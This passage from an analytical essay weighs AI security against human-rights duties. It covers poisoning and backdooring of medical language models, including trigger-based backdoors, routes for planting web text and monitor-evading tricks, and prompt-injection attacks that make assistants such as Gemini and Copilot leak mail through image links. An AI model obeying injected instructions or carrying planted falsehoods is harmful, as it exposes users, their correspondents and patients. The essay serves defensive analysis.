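Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. States can't weigh this right against other interests as they can with privacy, and the only exceptions are for absolutely necessary force, for example to defend someone from violence. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states also have positive obligations under Article 2. They must have rules and preventive measures that protect people on the roads, and a legal system that can establish how someone died and who was responsible. The Court doesn't expect authorities to prevent every death or to carry an impossible burden.

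The preventive duty seems to require more than a list of threats. Regulation 155 (available on EUR-Lex) defines a threat as something that may harm "a system, organization or individual", which covers harm to the cyclist at the junction as well as to the carmaker. UL Solutions recommends calculating a separate risk value for each stakeholder, and an approval authority could ask to see the value for people outside the car. It could also require whole-vehicle tests with patched and fake signs. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to test 14 signs, which is practical for a manufacturer, though tests at road speed would need a closed track.

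Wang and colleagues told all the manufacturers about their results and agreed not to identify the cars. This keeps attackers from learning which car to target, but it also means that the owners of car 2 don't know that a printed patch can hide a stop sign from their car. A regulator with a duty to protect life should at least know which car it is, so that it can check whether the manufacturer has fixed the fault and order a recall if it hasn't. In 2015, a manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers remotely took control of the steering and brakes of one of its cars.

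Type approval may also miss an attack by the supplier itself. The NIS Cooperation Group lists among its 14 top risks that a hostile state could tamper with the training of a driving system so that it misbehaves in a particular place or after a particular command. Ordinary approval tests would be unlikely to trigger such a backdoor. The group considers the current rules insufficient against suppliers under government pressure and recommends that member states be able to exclude such suppliers from critical supply chains.

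After a fatal crash, investigators would need to know what the camera recorded and how the model classified it. Regulation 157 already requires automated lane-keeping systems to have a black box that stores data on the system and the driver. To cover sign recognition, the box would need to keep the images in which the car detected a sign or should have detected one. If a sticker on the sign misled the model, someone may have peeled it off by the time the police arrive, and without the images the crash would look like an ordinary driver's mistake. Keeping a few seconds of video from around the time of the crash would be enough, and would intrude much less on other people's privacy than storing every journey.

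## A medical language model trained on web text

An attacker can try to change a medical chatbot's answers years in advance by putting false text on web pages that a developer will later collect as training data. A sticker on a road sign, by contrast, fools a car only while it is on the sign. F-Secure knew which customers sent it data, but a developer who trains on web text collects it from strangers.

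### How a model learns from scraped text

A program copies web pages, strips out menus, discards pages that look like junk and joins the rest into a training set. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For any start of a sentence, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data, and no step in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

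Suppose that 1,000 pages say whether a common vaccine is safe, and ten of them say it isn't. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give the false answer a probability of 1%. If an attacker added 90 false pages, that would rise to about 9%. For a rare drug interaction that only three pages describe, all correctly, 30 false pages would raise it from zero to 91%. Real models also learn from related text, so their probabilities won't follow page counts this closely, but false claims should be easiest to plant on subjects with little true text.

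After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. A hospital or software company may then fine-tune it on its own medical text.

### Getting text into the collection

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data. The first exploits large datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pages separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and choose what later users download from it. The second exploits Wikipedia's official snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the false version into the snapshot, even if a volunteer corrects the article minutes later.

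Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way, which would have been about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set. Wikipedia matters less in Dolma 3, where it supplies 0.067% of the documents and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying an expired domain doesn't change the copies already archived.

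Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route through the wider web and found one in public comment sections. They checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in the stored copies with short false ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's own tools. The comment survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training set is therefore

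$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$

To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post on about 6,300, which is easy with automated tools. Graf and colleagues didn't post on real websites, and they acknowledge that some sites may have bot protections that don't show in the stored pages. They also ruled out online advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page before its adverts load.

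### False vaccine claims in a medical training set

In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how false medical text in training data affects a language model. They used The Pile, a public training set that includes medical literature. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the three medical topics they chose appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic with it, and trained models on the altered copies. The models gave more harmful answers on that topic and on medical topics the researchers hadn't altered.

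The team then tested a smaller share of poisoned text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The team had generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours, so producing that many was not difficult.

The outcome was the number of harmful completions of prompts designed to bring them out, so the rate for patients' ordinary questions could be quite different. The 4.8% is a relative increase, meaning that a poisoned model gives about 105 harmful completions for every 100 from a clean one. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at the same dose, but a clean model also makes mistakes, so that figure alone doesn't show how many of the errors the poisoning caused.

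### Why the benchmarks missed it

The most popular open benchmarks for medical models couldn't detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based. A hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 exam questions, ten of them about vaccines, and a poisoned model gets three more of those ten wrong. Its score falls from 70% to 69.7%, which nobody would notice because chance alone moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points.

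A general measure of language quality doesn't help either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a known share of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

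$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of corrupted tokens, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and training time. Suppose that corrupting 1% of tokens raises perplexity by 5%. If $a$ is 1, corrupting 0.001% raises it by 0.005%. If $a$ is only a half, the increase is still less than 0.2%. A developer comparing two training runs would probably put that down to chance.

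Exam questions also test something different from what patients need. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) showed that language models don't reliably refuse illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A model can therefore answer an exam question correctly and still write medical misinformation when asked.

An attacker can also produce a model like this without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1% of a trained model's parameters planted false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A hospital that downloads an unofficial copy of a model is exposed to this attack even if the original training data was clean.

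### Why 250 documents were enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of its training data, often 0.1%. Larger models, which train on more text, therefore seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

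The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse.

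With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the perplexity increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, and the share they make up shrinks as the training set grows:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
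| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length. Varying the amount of clean data for the two smaller models from half to double the usual amount made little difference.

A likely reason is that no clean page contains the trigger. In terms of the vaccine example, the poisoned pages have no true pages to compete with, and adding clean text doesn't create any. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

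Two other backdoors also depended on the number of poisoned examples. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected it. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own data, a dishonest contractor would therefore need to add only a fairly small number of records to plant a backdoor.

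None of these backdoors gives false medical advice. Anthropic's account of the study calls the gibberish behaviour low-stakes and leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, some of which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Patients won't type a trigger that appears on no legitimate page. An attacker who wants to reach them needs a trigger they do type, such as the name of a drug, and the poisoned pages would then compete with the many legitimate pages about that drug.

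### Does the fixed number apply to false beliefs?

Graf and colleagues' experiments from 2026 come closer to the medical case. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing claims that favoured one of two rivals, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured one. A clean model did so a little over half the time. They set the poison as a percentage of tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute amounts are easy to work out. Some pairs of models saw almost the same amount of poison although one was eleven times larger:

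| Model size (parameters) | Share of poisoned tokens | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference after pretraining | Rise left after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

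After pretraining, models that saw the same amount of poison had shifted by about the same amount, although the poison's share of their training data differed tenfold. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' result and extends it from backdoors to opinions, at least at these small sizes. The pattern may not hold for questions with a settled answer on the web, such as whether a common vaccine is safe, because the web has no settled answer about which of two brands is better.

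More encouragingly, the last column shows that instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in the larger models, and at 1.3 billion parameters it left no more than 3.3 points at any dose. Other evidence on whether poison survives later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite one study in which a gibberish backdoor survived instruction tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another in which backdoors were more persistent in larger models, though the researchers in that study planted them after pretraining.

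Graf and colleagues also conclude that an attacker could reach the figure of 250 documents through comments. This conclusion is hasty, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 3% as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The gibberish would also be easier to remove than false claims. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do, it stripped out gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so well-written false claims are the greater danger for a medical model.

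Claims about health care have gone beyond this evidence. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) presents it as established that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can backdoor medical AI regardless of dataset size. Its main example, a lung-cancer model that an insider corrupts with 250 images, is hypothetical. The example does illustrate how such an attack could go undetected for years, because the missed cancers resemble known disparities in care and nobody looks for another cause.

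### Checking the answers instead of the data

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds attack trees for a health care system around three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and making the system unavailable. Under the first goal, a hospital could list poisoned web text, an altered model file and false records in its fine-tuning data as possible attacks. The hospital can guard against altered files and false records itself, but the developer controls the web text used for training, and the hospital usually can't inspect it.

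Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender examines the dataset and the trained model. That is true for the developer. For the hospital, SHERPA's advice to monitor incoming data in real time comes too late, since the poisoned documents entered the training data before the model existed. The nearest equivalent is to monitor the model's answers.

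Alber and colleagues proposed doing this with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links, such as from a drug to the diseases it treats. A program compares the claims in an answer with the graph and flags those that don't match. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall and precision, fits a precision nearer 80%, but the difference is small.

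These are good test results, but precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If one in five of the tested answers was harmful, the check must have flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a clinic where one answer in 100 is harmful, 1,000 answers would produce about nine correct alarms and 52 false ones, and a busy doctor might start dismissing the alarms. Someone also has to keep the graph up to date, or the check will flag new treatments as errors.

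Asking a second model is cheaper, but two models trained on the same web pages may have learned the same false claim. The hospital can also write its own test questions about the vaccines and drugs its patients ask about most. A few hundred questions on one topic would reveal a change that a general benchmark misses.

### Deliberate poison and ordinary falsehood

A language model can give bad medical advice without being attacked. The web contained false claims about vaccines long before anyone trained a language model on it, and *When Helpfulness Backfires* studied models that are not known to have been poisoned. *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* (2025) found that older versions of ChatGPT had modest medical abilities and warned that misplaced trust could lead the public to rely on them for self-diagnosis.

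Ordinary errors probably do more harm in total than poisoned training data. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 medical questions a month and 3% of its answers, or 3,000, are harmful. If 500 of those questions are about one vaccine and poisoning raises the rate for them to 10%, it adds 35 harmful answers. As in the bank's case, the average doesn't show who is harmed. All 35 answers go to people deciding about the same vaccine, and some of those answers may leave a child unprotected.

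Poisoning and ordinary misinformation mostly call for the same protection, because a check on answers doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong. Poisoning needs separate attention where an attacker can flood a subject that few honest pages cover, or hide a fault behind a trigger that no tester will try, which ordinary misinformation rarely does. Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant, so for now a hospital has more reason to worry about ordinary errors, unless it fine-tunes on data from people it can't vouch for.

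### What patients can know

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this right to include access to health information and good-quality care. States may work towards the right gradually, within their resources. Even so, a health service that offers patients a chatbot is providing health information, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence of that information's quality if the benchmark can't detect the errors that matter.

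A patient's informed consent to treatment is valid only if they have been told about its purpose and risks, and the European Court of Human Rights protects this under Article 8 of the European Convention. If a woman refuses a vaccine because a hospital's assistant greatly overstated its side effects, her decision is based on false information, and so is her doctor's advice if he relied on the same assistant. On a website she could at least have seen who published the claim, but a model combines what it learned from many pages and usually doesn't show which ones it used. The assistant could link each medical claim to a guideline that she or her doctor can open, though someone would still have to check that the guideline supports the claim.

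The risk also varies with the patient's language. Graf and colleagues note that when a language has little text on the web, an attacker needs fewer pages to supply a large share of that text. The covenant prohibits discrimination by language. A hospital that tests its assistant only in English would not find out if its Somali-speaking patients were getting worse advice.

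## An assistant that reads email and calendars

Assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions about a user's email, calendar and files. Gemini can also act for the user, for example by deleting a meeting or turning on the lights. These assistants retrieve new text whenever someone uses them, so an attacker can reach them at any time by sending an email, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a medical chatbot through its training data has to act before the developer trains the model.

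### How a message turns into an instruction

Suppose a woman asks her assistant what meetings she has this week. The software copies the entries from her calendar into the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. The prompt then contains the developer's instructions, her question and the titles of her meetings, including one written by a stranger who sent her an invitation.

The model then produces an answer or a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that the software carries out. If the stranger's title reads like an instruction, the model may produce the tool call he wants. The software runs it with the woman's permissions because it came from her session, so the stranger doesn't need to guess a password or install anything.

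In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the contents of the form to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

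David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

Users also want their assistants to act on requests in emails. If a customer writes, "Please send me the invoice by Friday," the user may be happy for the assistant to handle the request, but the assistant can't tell from the wording alone whether it should.

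### Fourteen threats to Gemini users

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) analysed such attacks on the Gemini web and mobile apps and on the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They adapted the scoring procedure that carmakers use to rate the risk to a private user. The user's assets include her emails and files, the apps on her phone, the windows and boiler that the assistant controls, and her location and state of mind. The attackers they considered include burglars, marketers, a boss and a spouse, who need the victim's email address but no knowledge of machine learning.

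Gemini already had a safeguard. Separate agents handle the calendar, the mail and the home devices, and only a central model can start them, so the calendar agent can't open a window in the user's home by itself. But the calendar agent passes its output, including the stranger's title, to the central model. In several demonstrations, the harmful action came only after the user sent another ordinary message, such as a thank-you.

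The impact of a threat is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The theft of emails has a critical impact because emails are sensitive. Its likelihood is

$\dfrac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$

The six scores mean that the attacker needs only a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, no special moment, nothing but the victim's address, less than a day to prepare, and a victim who asks an everyday question. Anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating:

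| Threat | Risk at the time of the study | Risk with the researchers' proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user through a video call, opening her windows, stealing her emails, a worm that spreads to her contacts | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing her meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching the lights, finding her location | High | Low |
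| Spam, adding or deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues write that 73% of the threats rate high to critical, but ten of the 14 threats they list do, which is 71%. The count doesn't depend much on the exact scores, since the same ten would still rate high or above if each likelihood total were four points lower.

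As in the carmakers' procedure, the scores leave out how often an attack works. Nassi and colleagues filmed the attacks on their own accounts but don't report success rates over repeated attempts. Of the 14 attacks, the disinformation case relies on another researcher's demonstration, and the worm is an extension of the email theft. Attacks that open other apps work only on Android phones.

Whether the attack works also depends on the victim's calendar settings, since users can choose to show only invitations from senders they know. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default. The stricter setting wouldn't help a woman whose husband wants to know where she is, because he is among her contacts.

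### What Google changed, and what the later scores mean

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then added confirmations before sensitive actions, improved its removal of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers that try to filter out malicious instructions. It says it reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and that the defences held. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, but the researchers filmed the attacks on its live services.

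The lower scores in the table are estimates, not test results. Nassi and colleagues re-rated the threats assuming that an assistant had five safeguards they propose. The assistant would keep each agent's context separate, check inputs and outputs with fixed rules, compare its behaviour with and without outside text, ask the user before acting on outside data, and stop one request from setting off a chain of actions. They estimated that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge of AI, the details of the safeguards and several months.

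With those estimates the likelihood is 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the total would rise by one point and the likelihood to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely". All six threats now rated medium would then return to high. The improvement therefore depends on a guess about the effort needed to beat the safeguards.

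### EchoLeak, and how Microsoft closed it

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read the emails and files that its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email to an employee could make Copilot leak this material. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed how it worked.

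The employee doesn't have to open the email. When she later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the hidden instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Her app tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. At most, she sees what looks like a broken image.

The attack had to get past several protections. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a normal request to a colleague. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not catch one way of writing them. The app blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

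According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the leak could include anything in Copilot's context, meaning whatever it had retrieved or been given for the conversation. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Security published its findings in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

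Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first case of its kind in a deployed product. But the software developer Simon Willison had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products, though those usually needed a click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. An email assistant almost always needs the first two, so Microsoft mostly worked on the third. Reddy and Gujral report that the company began stripping certain links and images from outside messages and offered options to restrict Copilot's use of external email.

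### New ways out in 2026

Closing one exit left others. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more ways in which an email could make Copilot leak data without a click. The team that found EchoLeak, by then part of the network company Cato Networks, had used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the three exits:

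- Copilot put data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot created a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software opened the link.
- Copilot ran program code that sent the data out directly, although the code was supposed to run without network access.

Microsoft's filter for injected instructions failed against all three. The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes, and Microsoft finished patching them on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

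ReLeak also shows how the system diagram at the start of a risk analysis can omit relevant services. Microsoft presumably built image fetching and document processing for other purposes, and an analyst who drew only Copilot, the mailbox and the user's screen would have left them out.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose emails, calendar details and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 and the US database at 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft lowered its score because the victim has to click, whereas the database counted the attack as needing no user action. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than the database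 did. In August Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes as a chain of flaws exploited through malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched both SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

ChatGPT had a different weakness. It runs each account's code in a separate container, and the containers can't contact each other. However, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they could all reach the same internal software store, and that Check Point researchers used the store to leave notes that other accounts' containers could read. After a victim opened a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker, ChatGPT took data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. OpenAI has closed this route.

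Researchers found all of these flaws, and nobody has reported a victim, but criminals are trying the technique. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described real phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Even if the recipient ignored the message, her assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Barracuda didn't say how common such emails were. Doubts about whether criminals would bother with mathematical attacks on models hardly apply here, because an injection can be a plain sentence.

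The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there are none. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research tool, let attackers extract a user's Gmail data directly from OpenAI's servers, so the theft could leave no trace on the user's computer or in her employer's monitoring. Only the provider could see it, so a company that buys an assistant has to rely on the provider to look.

### How published defences did against adaptive attacks

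Several of these attacks got past filters built to stop them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how common this is by trying adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model.

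One of their methods was an automated search, in which a language model rewrites an attack again and again, guided by a score for how close each version came. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own successes. For some of the injection defences, they could compare the results directly with earlier tests on known attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Result with known attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
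|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Success rate as low as 1% | Success rate above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Success rate as low as 1% | Success rate above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Success rate of 2% | Success rate of 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text distracts a model from a secret test task | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |

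Four of the defences were separate models that screen text for injections. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many successful attacks looked like routine office messages, such as a note about a new company policy, so a stricter filter would also have blocked a lot of legitimate email. Attacks got past the two jailbreak defences in 96% to 100% of cases.

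People did even better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants together beat all 40 challenges. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of these challenges. The contestants' 100% means only that somebody eventually beat each challenge, and most attempts may have failed.

The contestants could also watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. A stranger who emails a company can't see these, but he can buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on his own account. That also weakens David C's suggestion to look for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack, because the early failures would show up in the attacker's account, not the victim's.

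These results cast doubt on the re-rating of Gemini's risks, which was based on the assumption that beating the safeguards takes a cluster of processors and months of work. They don't refute it, because Nasr and colleagues tested defences one at a time, mostly in simulated tasks, whereas Nassi and colleagues propose combining defences.

One of the tested defences, MELON, resembles the proposal to compare the assistant's behaviour with and without outside text. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker did, partly because the attacker could tell the model, in the inserted text, to behave well during the second run. That trick would fail if the second run contained no outside text.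 But then an honest request, such as "accept the time Maria suggests", would also give different results in the two runs, and the user would have to confirm it.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

None of the 12 defences restricts what a deceived model can do. David C recommends starting with such restrictions. He advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the assistant has, and to put ordinary program code, which does not follow instructions written in emails, between the model and its tools. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant could not open the user's other mail while reading a stranger's email.

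CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies this idea in more detail. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in Tom's latest message:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the mailbox, writes a short program: find Tom's latest message, extract the address, send the minutes there.
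2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads Tom's message and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

Instructions hidden in Tom's message can change the address but can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox. If they change the address to a stranger's, the rule can block the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the minutes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which only restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the program send confidential data in a plausible message.

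The protection makes the assistant less useful. The privileged model has to write the plan before the assistant reads the mail, so it can't plan for "do what my manager asks in her last email", since the steps are in the email. The rule would also stop the assistant from sending the minutes if Tom really had a new address. Under the simpler rule about privileges, an assistant couldn't read a customer's proposed date, check the user's calendar and reply, which is a job many people would want an assistant for.

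Developers also have to write the rules for every tool and keep them correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python, because features of the language make it hard to guarantee where information will flow, and suggests a purpose-built language. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds temporal logic, a formal way to state what must happen and in what order, to check plans before they run.

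Asking the user to confirm risky actions, as Google now does, takes less work to build, but people get used to saying yes. If an assistant asks 20 times a day and an attack comes once a year, the user approves about 7,300 harmless requests for every harmful one.

### Reliability depends on permissions

Some invented figures show how much the permissions matter. A company has 5,000 employees, whose assistants each process 50 outside messages a day. If one message in 10,000 contains an injection and 30% of injections work, the company faces 25 attacks a day, of which seven or eight succeed. Each success is a data leak if the assistants can send data out. Otherwise it is a misleading answer, which is bad but much easier to correct.

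A better model would help too. If it cut the success rate to 1%, an attack would succeed once every four days. But Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a 1% rate measured with known attacks may not hold once attackers adapt. A limit enforced by ordinary code doesn't depend on that rate, although code can have flaws too, as Copilot's supposedly isolated code runner did.

The same model can therefore be reliable enough in one company and too dangerous in another. A buyer can't judge this from a score for the model alone and needs to know which data the assistant can reach, whose text it reads and how information can leave. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

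Limiting an assistant's permissions doesn't prevent every attack. Abusive messages, spam and phishing, three of the 14 threats to Gemini users, can work through the assistant's reply alone. An assistant can call a criminal's email urgent in a summary without doing anything forbidden, and an employee who believes the summary may send the money herself.

### People who never used the assistant

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also explicitly protects correspondence. An assistant that leaks a mailbox exposes the people who wrote to its owner as well as the owner. If a patient writes to her doctor about a pregnancy and the doctor's AI assistant leaks the message, the patient loses control of that information. She may never have heard of the assistant, and she couldn't have changed its settings.

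The analysis of Gemini scores only the impact on the user, so it leaves out harm to the user's correspondents. It gives a worm that would spread to everyone the victim writes to the same critical impact as the theft of a single mailbox. The two differ greatly on the Council of Europe's variables, though even one leak has a wide scope, because a mailbox might contain messages from 800 people. An organisation could rate the risk to correspondents separately.

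A public hospital or benefits office that gives its staff such an assistant has to justify the access under Article 8. Letting it read whole mailboxes seems hard to call necessary if a few shared folders would do. Confidentiality labels help less than one might expect. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite policies against it. Microsoft acknowledged the fault, which involved no attacker, and has since fixed it.

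David C advises organisations to log enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output. A log of all that would be a second copy of everybody's correspondence, and an attractive target. But without any log, the hospital couldn't find out whose letters had leaked and warn them. It could do that with a record of which messages the assistant retrieved and where it sent data, without storing the text of the letters again.

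## Scanning private photos for child abuse images

A photo scanner searches private pictures for evidence of a crime by their owner, whereas Gemini and Copilot read private messages to help the user. A scanner's error can therefore lead the police to investigate an innocent person. In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner that would look for known images of child sexual abuse among iPhone users' photos. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion.

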